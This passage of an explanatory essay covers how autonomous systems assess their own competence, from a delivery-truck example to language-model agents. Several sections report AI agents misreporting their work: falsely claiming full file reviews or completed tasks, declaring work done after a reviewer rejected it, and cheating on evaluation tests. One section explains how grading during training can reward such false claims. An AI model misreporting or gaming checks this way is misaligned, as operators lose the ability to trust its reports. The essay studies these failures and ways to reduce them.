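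In these experiments, the classifiers were wrong on 20 or 50 per cent of images, and the rescue robot on 30 per cent of its recommendations. If a real truck fails on only 1 run in 100, its dispatcher may see "very good confidence" for months and start approving runs without looking. A session of an hour or two cannot reproduce this habit.

Field trials also require many runs because failures are rare. Suppose accurate reports reduce the share of doomed runs that dispatchers approve from 80 to 50 per cent. Researchers would need about 40 doomed runs in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this large improvement. If 5 per cent of runs are doomed, they would need about 1,600 runs in total, and more if each dispatcher handles many of them. They would also have to find out which of the cancelled runs would have failed. In an online game, researchers can generate as many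 failures as they want and replay every cancelled run, so it is a sensible place to compare designs before a trial with real trucks.

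## When the self-model is wrong

Suppose the doughnut truck's best road crosses a bridge. The truck's model covers a gang that gives chase but not one that hides and waits, and it puts the chance of capture on this road at 5 per cent. But the gang now hides at the bridge on 37 nights in 100 and always catches the truck on those nights. The truck has to escape both the chase and the ambush, so its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.63, or about 60 per cent.

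If a delivery earns 600 points, a capture loses 1,200 and the lowest acceptable result is 0, the outcome score simplifies to I_O = (1 − 3p)/(1 + p), where p is the chance of capture.

| | In the truck's model | On the real road |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of capture | 5% | 40% |
| Average surplus | 570 | 360 |
| Average shortfall | 60 | 480 |
| Outcome score | 0.81 | −0.14 |
| Average result per run | +510 | −120 |

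The dispatcher sees "very good confidence" and approves a run that loses 120 points on average. Simulating more runs would make the score more precise but still wrong. With 100 simulated runs, the score would nearly always fall between 0.64 and 0.96, and with 10,000 it would usually fall between 0.79 and 0.83.

### From a wrong model to misplaced trust

The bridge is an instance of a general argument:

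1. The system computes its competence report from its own model of the task.
2. A hazard missing from the model is missing from every simulated run.
3. Outcome assessment and solver quality therefore stay high.
4. Operators rely more on a system that reports high confidence.
5. Operators therefore rely more on the system in situations where they should rely on it less.

The first claim is true of most of FaMSeC, but the model validity and past performance factors use logs of real runs, so they can include evidence that the simulations lack.

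A hazard missing from the model can still affect the simulations through the data. If engineers had estimated the chance of capture from recent deliveries over the bridge, the model would put it near 40 per cent even though it didn't include ambushes. The forecast goes wrong when the hazard is new, too rare to appear in the data, or confined to certain nights. Omissions can also make a system underconfident. If the gang gave up its chases early to save petrol, as Israelsen and colleagues imagine, the truck would be safer than it predicts. But because the planner selects the road with the best prospects in the model, it tends to favour roads whose dangers the model underestimates.

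Solver quality stays at about 1 in the bridge example because both planners' routes cross the same simulated bridge. That score is correct, since the truck's planner is as good as the reference planner. It is misleading only if the dispatcher treats it as evidence about the road.

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that people rely more on a confident system even when it is no more accurate. The researchers asked 126 people to identify the American city in each of a series of photographs. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group.

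| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

The figures are consistent if the misuse rate is the share of adopted advice that was wrong and the disuse rate is the share of rejected advice that was right. Overstating the AI's confidence by ten points raised adoption of its advice by 13 points and cut the benefit of having the AI by about 40 per cent.

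These results support the last two steps of the argument, but incompletely. Every group saw a confidence figure, so the experiment shows that a false figure is worse than an accurate one, but not that it is worse than no figure. The photographs also gave participants little outside information about when the AI would fail, whereas a dispatcher who has heard about the ambush from another driver can cancel the run whatever the screen shows.

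### Where false confidence comes from

A model can be wrong in several ways, and each leaves different evidence.

| Source of error | Example | Factor that could reveal it | Earliest likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing variable | The model contains no ambushes | Past performance, if the record includes captures at the bridge | After the first few captures, by this truck or another |
| Changed conditions | The gang buys faster motorcycles | Model validity | During a run, once the sensors have recorded enough of the gang's movements |
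| Damage to the robot | A worn tyre makes the truck slide on bends | Model validity, by comparing commanded with actual movement | Soon after departure, or in a test drive at the depot |
| Misread goal | The dispatcher wants whole doughnuts, but the rewards count only arrival | Intent alignment | When the dispatcher reviews a planned route, or when a customer complains |
| Standard the truck can meet without doing the task | The standard is "not caught", and the truck stays in the depot | Possibly intent alignment | When somebody looks at the simulated runs |

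Damage is probably the easiest to detect, because the truck gets new evidence every time it moves. But detecting it doesn't guarantee a better forecast. In the earlier experiments with assumption checkers, a simulated robot with badly damaged wheels kept predicting success long after its checkers had detected the damage.

A misread goal can make the truck's performance record wrong as well as its forecast. If the software counts every arrival as a success, a hundred deliveries of crushed doughnuts will be recorded as excellent past performance. Model validity may also be high, because the truck's model can still predict every movement correctly.

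Even if its predictions are accurate, the truck in the depot example could get a perfect outcome score of 1 by never leaving. Staying put is one of its five actions, and a truck that stays at the depot may never meet the gang. More accurate simulation would then give the same score. Adding a second standard, such as arrival by a deadline, would fix this.

### How far the factors check one another

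Israelsen and colleagues' comparison with the Dunning–Kruger effect covers the cause of overconfidence as well as the overconfidence itself. People often need the same knowledge to do a job well and to judge whether they have done it well. Similarly, a truck whose model contains no ambushes can't plan around them or count them among its risks. The comparison fits less well on the direction of the error, because a faulty model can also make a machine underrate itself.

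Researchers credit FaMSeC with two protections against a wrong self-model: one factor can give reason to doubt another, and an outsider sets the competence standards. They concede that these protections are limited because most of the data behind the scores still comes from the agent's own model of the task.

On the first night of the ambush, neither protection works. The logs come from months when the gang only chased, so they fit the model. The truck has completed its recent runs, so past performance is high. The standard, arrival without capture, is what the dispatcher wants, but the truck applies it to simulated runs in which nobody hides at the bridge. None of the four high scores contains any information about the ambush, even though they look like four separate pieces of evidence.

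Faulty sensors can hide an error for longer. FaMSeC assesses decision-making and largely assumes that perception works. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that an agent can at best "only detect whatever it is designed to look for". If the roadside sensors detect only moving motorcycles, the log will show an empty bridge on nights when the gang is waiting there in ambush. The model also predicts an empty bridge, so model validity will stay high until the gang catches the truck.

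### Whether people notice

Only 26 per cent of the participants who worked with Li and colleagues' overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident. They had little chance of doing so, because they had completed ten practice tasks before they were asked and had not learned which answers were right. Even with the answers, ten tasks would have been too few, because an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time gets seven or fewer right in about a third of ten-task tests.

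The harm also depends on how often the system is wrong. When a classifier gets 14 of 15 labels right, people who check its work do about equally well whether it flags one label as doubtful or five. When it gets only 10 of 15 right, they leave more errors uncorrected if it flags one than if it flags five.

The machine's judgement may influence people's own. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's stated confidence while they worked with it, and stayed closer to it when they later worked alone. Real-time feedback weakened the effect. A dispatcher who has read "very good confidence" every night for a month may therefore feel surer about the bridge without having learned anything about it.

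People also need feedback to adjust to an adviser's record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had been right four times persuaded 95 per cent of them on the fifth question. One that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent expected by chance. Without feedback, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, and one that was always right 38 per cent. These chatbots argued their case in conversation, so the figures may overstate the influence of a one-line competence report, but they show that people can infer little about an adviser's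 accuracy from its advice alone.

With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for a biased confidence score. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI's answers were right from its stated confidence, and showed them the truth after each of 50 trials. Participants with an overconfident AI accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19 per cent in the last ten. Another group had an AI whose confidence was reversed, so that high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong. In this group, 44 per cent of people failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in each of the other groups.

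The overconfident AI was a favourable case because its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones. An ideal observer could have judged 97 per cent of its answers correctly by accepting only those with stated confidence above 75 per cent. This separation disappears when the self-model omits a hazard. The truck reports the same 95 per cent chance of success on ambush nights and quiet ones, so the dispatcher can learn that the true rate is 60 per cent but not which nights to cancel. If the gang starts to wait on whichever road the truck rates safest, high confidence will become a sign of danger, as in the reversed condition that many people failed to learn.

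The dispatcher learns that a truck is overconfident when it loses cargo, but cancelled runs give no feedback, so an underconfident truck may sit in the depot for months without anyone discovering that it would have succeeded.

### How trust falls and recovers

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) measured trust through bets. For each of 60 invented questions, participants saw an AI's answer and stated confidence, bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and then learned the result. After ten questions with reasonable confidence figures, some participants saw a run of wrong answers with stated confidence of 70 per cent or more. The remaining answers were normal again.

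| Confident errors in a row | Average bet after question 40 | Bets won after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 188 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 158 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 147 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 118 cents |

A single confident error had no clear effect on the bets, but five lowered them for the rest of the session. After seven or nine, people became better at judging the AI towards the end, though they still bet less than people who had seen no such errors. Five correct answers with low stated confidence did less damage. When the confident errors occurred only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell on both kinds of question, but less on the other kind. A dispatcher misled about the bridge might likewise trust the truck less on roads it models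 well.

Some of this caution was reasonable. By the fifth error, participants had typically seen about eight answers with stated confidence above 70 per cent, and five of those were wrong. Nobody told them that the fault had ended. The sessions lasted less than seven minutes on average, which is too short to show whether trust would return over weeks of good performance.

People's distrust of a system can lower their performance even when the system is more accurate than they are. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that feedback generally raised trust and performance over time, but that when following the AI had made someone's answer worse, their trust fell on the next task and their later performance also dropped. Without feedback, people who first encounter a system when it is right only half the time can keep losing trust in it even as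 it becomes fully reliable.

Warning people that an AI is miscalibrated only partly substitutes for correcting its confidence. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during the ten practice tasks. Of those with the overconfident AI, 74 per cent now identified it correctly, though this figure partly reflects whether they remembered being told. Their misuse rate fell from 41 to 32 per cent, but their disuse rate rose from 73 to 80 per cent, and the AI improved their accuracy no more than before. The sensible response was to subtract about ten points from each stated confidence. Many participants seem to have discounted the answers as well, although the AI was no less accurate than before.

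### Remedies

Data from outside the model is the most direct remedy. If the truck made ten real runs over the bridge, the chance of at least three captures would be 83 per cent at the true rate and about 1 per cent at the rate in the model. The test would probably expose the error, but the gang would capture four trucks on average. Records from other delivery companies could provide similar evidence without those losses, if the gang treats their trucks the same way. Test results also go out of date, since ten runs made before the gang changed its tactics would have supported the wrong figure.

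Engineers can use past surprises to allow for hazards they have not identified. Suppose 4 of the truck's last 50 runs failed for reasons its model did not include. Multiplying the model's 95 per cent chance of success by 46/50 gives 87 per cent, and the outcome score falls from 0.81 to 0.55. That score is still too high for the bridge, but it reflects how often the model has missed something before.

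A system can also report "unknown" when a task is unlike anything in its data. This works for hazards that change what the system observes, such as an unfamiliar road surface or a sensor reading outside its usual range. It would not work for the bridge if the hidden gang leaves every reading normal. Operators also need a rule for what to do next, such as sending a low-value load first, or they will treat "unknown" as "cancel". If "unknown" appears too often, it may cause the same disuse as the warnings about overconfidence.

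Independent monitors help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If two monitors each miss 20 per cent of hazards and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same hazard only 4 per cent of the time. If both rely on a sensor that misses 15 per cent of hazards, and each misses about 6 per cent of the rest, each still misses about 20 per cent, but about 15 per cent of hazards get past both. The second network in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* shares a source of failure with the classifier it monitors, because it works from features that the classifier extracted and so loses any detail of the image that those features lose.

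Two monitors that share a fault can mislead people more than one would, because people take agreement as confirmation. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered quiz questions with help from two AIs. Wrong AI advice misled teams on 1.7 per cent of the questions they had initially answered correctly, but on more than 10 per cent when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. A dispatcher's screen should therefore show when two monitors use the same sensors or model, or combine them into one report. A single unreliable signal can also do harm. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* cites a 2001 finding by Yeh and Wickens that cues meant to help people calibrate their trust can make that calibration worse.

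The last remedy is to limit when a competence report counts. An engineer could declare the truck's reports valid only on road networks where it has made enough real runs, within the tested range of temperatures and loads, and for a month after the last check against real results. Outside those limits, which the engineer can measure, the screen would show no score and the dispatcher would decide without one. The limits would not detect the ambush on its first night, but the monthly check would limit how long the truck could keep reporting 0.81.

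## Applying the framework to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model run in a loop. The model writes a command or a search query, ordinary software runs it, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Suppose the doughnut company asks such an agent to stop its website from accepting orders for days when the bakery is closed. Much like the dispatcher, the bakery's manager has to decide whether the agent is likely enough to succeed or a programmer should do the job.

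Israelsen and colleagues define their five factors for a Markov decision process, which the truck's software can simulate thousands of times. A language-model agent usually has no list of states, no transition probabilities and no separate solver. What it has learned about how websites respond to changes is stored in the network's weights, and engineers cannot use those weights directly to simulate repairs and count the successes. In software work, an engineer can instead let the agent attempt the real repair in a disposable copy of the website, an option that trucks lack.

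### The five factors for an agent that writes software

| Factor | What it becomes | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | A forecast that the repair will pass its tests | The model can state a number without simulating anything |
| Solver quality | A comparison with a stronger model or a larger reasoning budget | It needs tasks that somebody can already mark |
| Model validity | A check of the agent's statements about files and tools | The agent's beliefs are visible only when it states them |
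| Intent alignment | A comparison of the agent's reading of the request with what the manager meant | The agent has no explicit rewards to inspect |
| Past performance | Its verified record on similar tasks | A new version of the model makes the old record weaker evidence |

Solver quality applies fairly well to language-model agents. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with the much larger GLM-5.2 on 100 command-line tasks, allowing 32 attempts at each. On a single attempt, GLM-5.2 succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time and Tmax-9B, one of the small models, 55.1 per cent. Over 32 attempts, GLM-5.2 solved 92 per cent of the tasks at least once and Tmax-9B solved 84 per cent, so the small model can do many tasks that it often fails.

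The operator still needs a way to identify a successful attempt. The other small model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose correctly among its own 32 attempts on 54.2 per cent of tasks. GLM-5.2 chose correctly from the same attempts on 64.6 per cent, and a perfect judge would have done so on 85 per cent. A manager could use such figures to decide whether to pay for a stronger model to do the work or to check it. But the figures come from tasks with automatic tests, and the bakery may have no test for a fault that nobody has fixed yet.

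Agents do not reliably compare their own model with one they can delegate to. In one task in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents could pass astronomy questions to a specialist model that was worse than their own, and they rarely declined to use it.

For model validity, the agent's log takes the place of the truck's sensor records. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files that fitted within each model's input limit. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model. By this lenient measure, 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs missed at least one file. More than half of those runs explicitly claimed a full review. Operators can use the log to disprove an agent's claim to have read a file, but not to check whether the model understood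 what it read.

Agents can also work with a faulty model that somebody else wrote. Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a test in which an agent must measure the heat properties of an unknown material. The agent has a simulator that may lack some of the real physics, and it can design four further experiments. When the simulator lacked some of the physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning setting, so a low score for model validity may sometimes call for more reasoning time instead of a better simulator.

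Intent alignment becomes easier in one respect, because the agent can restate the request in plain words before it starts and the manager can correct it, but it remains hard to test afterwards. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) set ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to work on open conjectures in geometry. Two of its answers were correct for the questions as written, but only because the researchers had accidentally left out conditions. In one, setting a quantity to zero made an equation impose no real constraint. A computer check of the proof could not have revealed the omission, because the proof was valid.

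Ordinary software requests leave out conditions too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to add a drop-down list to a web page. It changed one form, the program built without errors, and the agent reported that all changes were in place. The page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes.

Past performance needs the least adaptation. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a separate success rate for each family of tasks, updated only from verified outcomes. Verification matters because an agent may overstate its success. Suppose an agent reports success on 18 of 20 repairs, but tests confirm only 12. If engineers start the count at one success and one failure, the estimated success rate is 19/22 (86 per cent) using the agent's reports,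 but 13/22 (59 per cent) using the tests.

Even a record of test results depends on what counts as success. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. The model sometimes cheated on the tests. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR had little confidence in any of these figures.

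### Forecasts before, during and after the work

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked whether language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended the idea to software tasks. They used 100 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 100 lines across four files. For each task, a second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, this second copy could read the code but not run it. During the work, it saw the attempt so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change. In a final version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

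| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Stated a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Stated three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Stated after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Stated after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Confidence fell during the work and rose again once there was a finished change to review. The fall did little to distinguish failed attempts from successful ones, since average confidence for the two stayed within five points. The estimates seem to have followed how complete the work looked.

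Looking for bugs made the estimates more accurate but roughly doubled the cost per task. The Brier scores were still 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. A manager who knew each model's success rate could have made better forecasts by using that rate for every task, which would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found a different pattern in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, where they asked the working agent itself for an estimate after every tool call on 499 tasks from an easier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they progressed. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The models and prompts differed between the two studies, but part of the contrast may come from which agent makes the estimate. A fresh copy's input contains the half-finished repair, while the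 working agent's input also contains its own plan for finishing it.

Research tasks show more clearly when an estimate becomes informative. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open models questions that required long web searches or expert knowledge. Halfway through the longer runs, the models stated 77 per cent confidence on average but succeeded in 31 per cent of those runs. At that point, no measure of uncertainty had an average AUC above 60 per cent, where guessing gives 50. By the end, the models' stated confidence had an AUC of 85 per cent.

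The researchers attribute the late improvement to changes of direction. One agent looking for a former headmaster who became an ambassador reported confidence of 70, 65, 60 and 55 per cent over its first four searches. The fourth search combined the clues and led to the right man, and the agent then reported 85, 90 and 95 per cent. The first two figures applied to a line of search that the agent soon abandoned. Agents changed direction less often on command-line tasks, where each action changes the files and makes it harder to start over. On those tasks, the AUC halfway through was already between 66 and 78 per cent.

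An agent's confidence can help an operator decide when to intervene. Li, Yu and colleagues compared agents that paused to rethink whenever their confidence dropped with agents that finished the task, then started again if their final confidence was below 90 per cent. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers. A research agent can restart at little risk, but an agent that has already changed a live website may not be able to.

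Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent's confidence can be calibrated at each step without being calibrated for the whole run. For example, an agent may correctly report that each of the ten steps in a repair succeeds on 90 per cent of runs, but those figures alone do not determine how often the whole repair succeeds.

| How the failures fall | Runs with no failed step |
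|---|---|
| All ten steps fail together on the same runs | 90% |
| Steps fail independently | 35% |
| Each step fails on a different tenth of the runs | 0% |

The agent's estimate for each step is correct in all three cases. Someone who wants to know whether the website will work therefore has to ask the agent directly for the probability that it will, and test that estimate against the results of finished repairs.

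Newer models solve more of the same tasks than the coding models in these studies, but overconfidence persists on harder tasks. Khaitan and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of resolving. On the 87 that proved suitable for the test, its average estimate was 61.7 per cent, but it solved nine, or 10.3 per cent. Part of this gap comes from the selection, because a model that picks the problems with its highest estimates will tend to pick those where it has overestimated its chances, just as the truck's planner tends to choose roads whose dangers its model understates.

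The estimates nevertheless helped to rank the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with estimates of at least 75 per cent and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for 17 attempts would do better to choose the problems with the highest estimates than to choose at random, but should expect about four solutions rather than the at least 12 that the estimates imply.

### Four ways to obtain the estimate

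Asking the model how confident it is is the cheapest method and works with any product. Engineers can also compare repeated attempts, read the network's internal states, or train a separate predictor on the record of the run. Two studies each compared several of these methods on the same tasks. Li, Yu and colleagues tested stated confidence, token probabilities (the probabilities the network assigns to the words it writes) and agreement among eight attempts. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested three small coding models on command-line, database and Python tasks.

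| Method, applied to finished runs | Average AUC, research questions | Average AUC, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 84% | Not tested |
| Agreement among eight attempts | 82% | Not tested |
| Token probabilities | 75% | 55% |
| Separate predictor trained on the run | Not tested | 70% |
| Internal states when choosing actions | Not tested | 76% |

The first column covers the two models for which the researchers report repeated attempts. The columns cover different models and tasks, so the table does not show that asking a model is better than reading its internal states.

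Repeated attempts took eight times as much computation and brought no average improvement here, although they did better than stated confidence on the set of expert-level questions. They also fail when every attempt contains the same mistake. In one of Suvarna and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 times. If a reliable test identifies those failures, they are excellent evidence that the model can't do the task, but without such a test, 32 similar wrong answers look like agreement. The model's forecast for that task was 88 per cent, the same as that of GLM-5.2, which succeeded 26 times.

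Reading the network's internal states gave the best results in all nine combinations of model and coding task. It adds little computation but requires access to the network, which most customers of closed models don't have. The method also needs labelled successes and failures. Mammen and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of task, so their results do not show how well the method would work on other kinds, such as work on a bakery's website.

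The separate predictor in the comparison comes from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026). It uses changes in token probabilities over the whole run, whereas older methods used only the last action. A company could train such a predictor on its own logs if its model supplier provides those probabilities, but it would have to retrain the predictor when a new model behaves differently.

The wording of the question also matters. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asked 12 models about 38 kinds of task and found that the models' ratings of their own ability and of the effort a task required predicted correct answers better than their stated confidence did. A manager could therefore ask how hard the repair looks and use past results to convert the answer into a probability.

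### How training can reward sounding sure

A coding agent's last message is often the only competence report its operator sees. Smyth and colleagues studied code reviews by agents and classed 80.4 per cent of the incomplete ones as misleading, because the report either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

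Research agents have the same problem. The trade publication R&D World describes one that declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewing program rejected the work again.

When agents misreport their work, they mostly overstate their success. *AgentSWE* (2026) checked the final reports of agents that had to build or improve other agents against the records of their work. All nine reports that the records contradicted were claims of completion. In one, the model Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, one round after a judge had found no matching citations in its work. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure. With so few cases, the true error rate of such admissions could still be as high as 13 per cent. An operator can reasonably act on an admission of failure at once and check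 a claim of success before relying on it.

Training is a plausible cause of the false reports. Developers improve agents by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a report of finished work, 0 if it catches a false claim, and 0.4 for an honest report of partial work. When the agent has not finished, a false claim scores higher on average than an honest report unless the grader catches at least 60 per cent of false claims. Training could therefore produce false reports without anyone intending it and without the agent planning to deceive. Smyth and colleagues cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what graders reward, but their own experiment tested models that had already been trained, so it cannot show what caused the false reports.

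A different score, such as 1 minus the squared error used in the Brier score, can reward accurate confidence. If an agent succeeds on 30 per cent of tasks of some kind, it earns 0.43 on average by stating 90 per cent confidence and 0.79 by stating 30 per cent, which is the highest average any stated figure can earn.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, added such a score to the training of a small model that performs household chores in a text-based game. Calibration error fell from 42 points to below 12, and the model completed as many tasks as before. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise tasks it would probably fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, and an operator needs that distinction to decide whether to stop a run.

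Some of the improvement in such studies may come from simple cues such as step number and output length. In Hathidara's study, training on recorded runs from three environments raised the AUC of stated confidence to between 68 and 85 per cent. A predictor that used only those two variables reached between 79 and 86 per cent, and beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. The trained confidence still had some predictive value after Hathidara controlled for both variables.

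*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning could teach models to judge which problems they can solve while largely preserving their ability to solve them. This skill extended to unfamiliar kinds of problems. Overconfidence therefore comes at least partly from training, and developers can reduce it.

### How people read a model's confidence

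Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, taken from its token probabilities. They call the difference the calibration gap. If the model gives an answer a 60 per cent probability and people think the answer is 80 per cent likely to be right, the gap is 20 percentage points. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

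Readers overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps shrank.

The participants judged multiple-choice and short-answer questions, so the study does not directly measure how managers read reports on hours of work. The problem could be worse with those reports, because a coding agent typically lists changed files, passed tests and design decisions, and this detail may persuade a reader in the same way as a long explanation. One agent in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* had passed 225 tests before it reported "Done", but it had sent the finished code to the wrong place, an error that the accurate test count did not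 reveal.

Matching the wording to internal confidence also helps only if that confidence predicts success. Token probabilities barely predicted success on the coding tasks that Mammen and colleagues used, so a report that accurately reflected them would still mislead the manager.

### How much of the framework transfers

The strongest reason to expect the framework to transfer to software agents is that they can produce the evidence FaMSeC lacks. Engineers can let an agent fail at a repair in a copy of a website and lose only some computing time, whereas a real trial of the doughnut truck may destroy the truck. Every command leaves a record, so engineers can compare an agent's claims with its actions. Companies may also give agents thousands of similar tasks, which makes past performance far more useful than it is for a truck on a new road network.

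Stated confidence often ranks tasks or finished answers better than chance, and engineers can use past results to convert the ranking into probabilities. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using such scores only for ranking until engineers have recalibrated them. Kaddour and colleagues used recalibration to reduce the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's final estimates from 42 points to 1. But those estimates had an AUC of only 58 per cent, so the corrected forecasts must mostly have stayed near the average success rate of 35 per cent.

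The first argument against applying the framework to language models is that their confidence reports lack a simulation behind them. The truck's 85 per cent comes from a calculation that an engineer can inspect, whereas a language model can produce "85 per cent" as it produces any other text. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked models to predict features of their own responses, such as whether they would refuse a question. The models generally did badly, and larger ones were not consistently better.

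The factors also lose much of their independence. FaMSeC computes its scores with different programs, although most of them share one model of the task. If the manager asks a language-model agent for five scores, the same network produces all five, and a misreading of the request can affect every one. Asking other companies' models is a limited remedy, because they can make the same errors. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, all three models' advance forecasts of success or failure agreed on 87 per cent of tasks, and only 13 per cent of those shared forecasts were correct.

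The five questions therefore transfer better than the methods for answering them. The truck's self-assessment relies mostly on simulation, and its measure of past performance has no finished formula. A software agent's assessment should rely mostly on the verified record, which the agent's own forecast can adjust slightly.

A report on the bakery's website repair could look like this, with invented figures:

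| Part of the report | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 40%, from 50 tested repairs of this kind with similar stated confidence | Engineers' record for this version of the agent |
| Agent's own estimate | 85%, shown only as the basis for the line above | The agent |
| Alternative | A stronger model passes 60% of the same tests | Trials in copies of the website |
| Reading of the request | "Closed days" includes public holidays | The agent, for the manager to confirm |
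| Work completed | Opened 14 of 17 relevant files; ran all tests on the final version | The log |
| Not checked | Orders placed by telephone | The agent and a list kept by the engineers |

The first four lines are available before the work starts, although the agent may revise its reading of the request later. A program outside the agent should fill in the lines that come from records and logs, because the agent's summary of its own log may be wrong. The 40 per cent is based on 50 tested repairs, so it is uncertain by about 13 percentage points in either direction, and the report should give that range.

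Suppose a programmer would charge £200 for the repair, and checking the agent's attempt costs £100. If the check catches every failure and the programmer does the repair whenever the agent fails, trying the agent first costs an average of £100 plus £200 times its chance of failure. This is cheaper than hiring the programmer immediately only if the agent succeeds more than half the time. Based on the agent's own estimate of 85 per cent, the manager would expect to spend £130 and would try the agent. At its recorded success rate of 40 per cent, the expected cost is £220, so the manager should hire the programmer.
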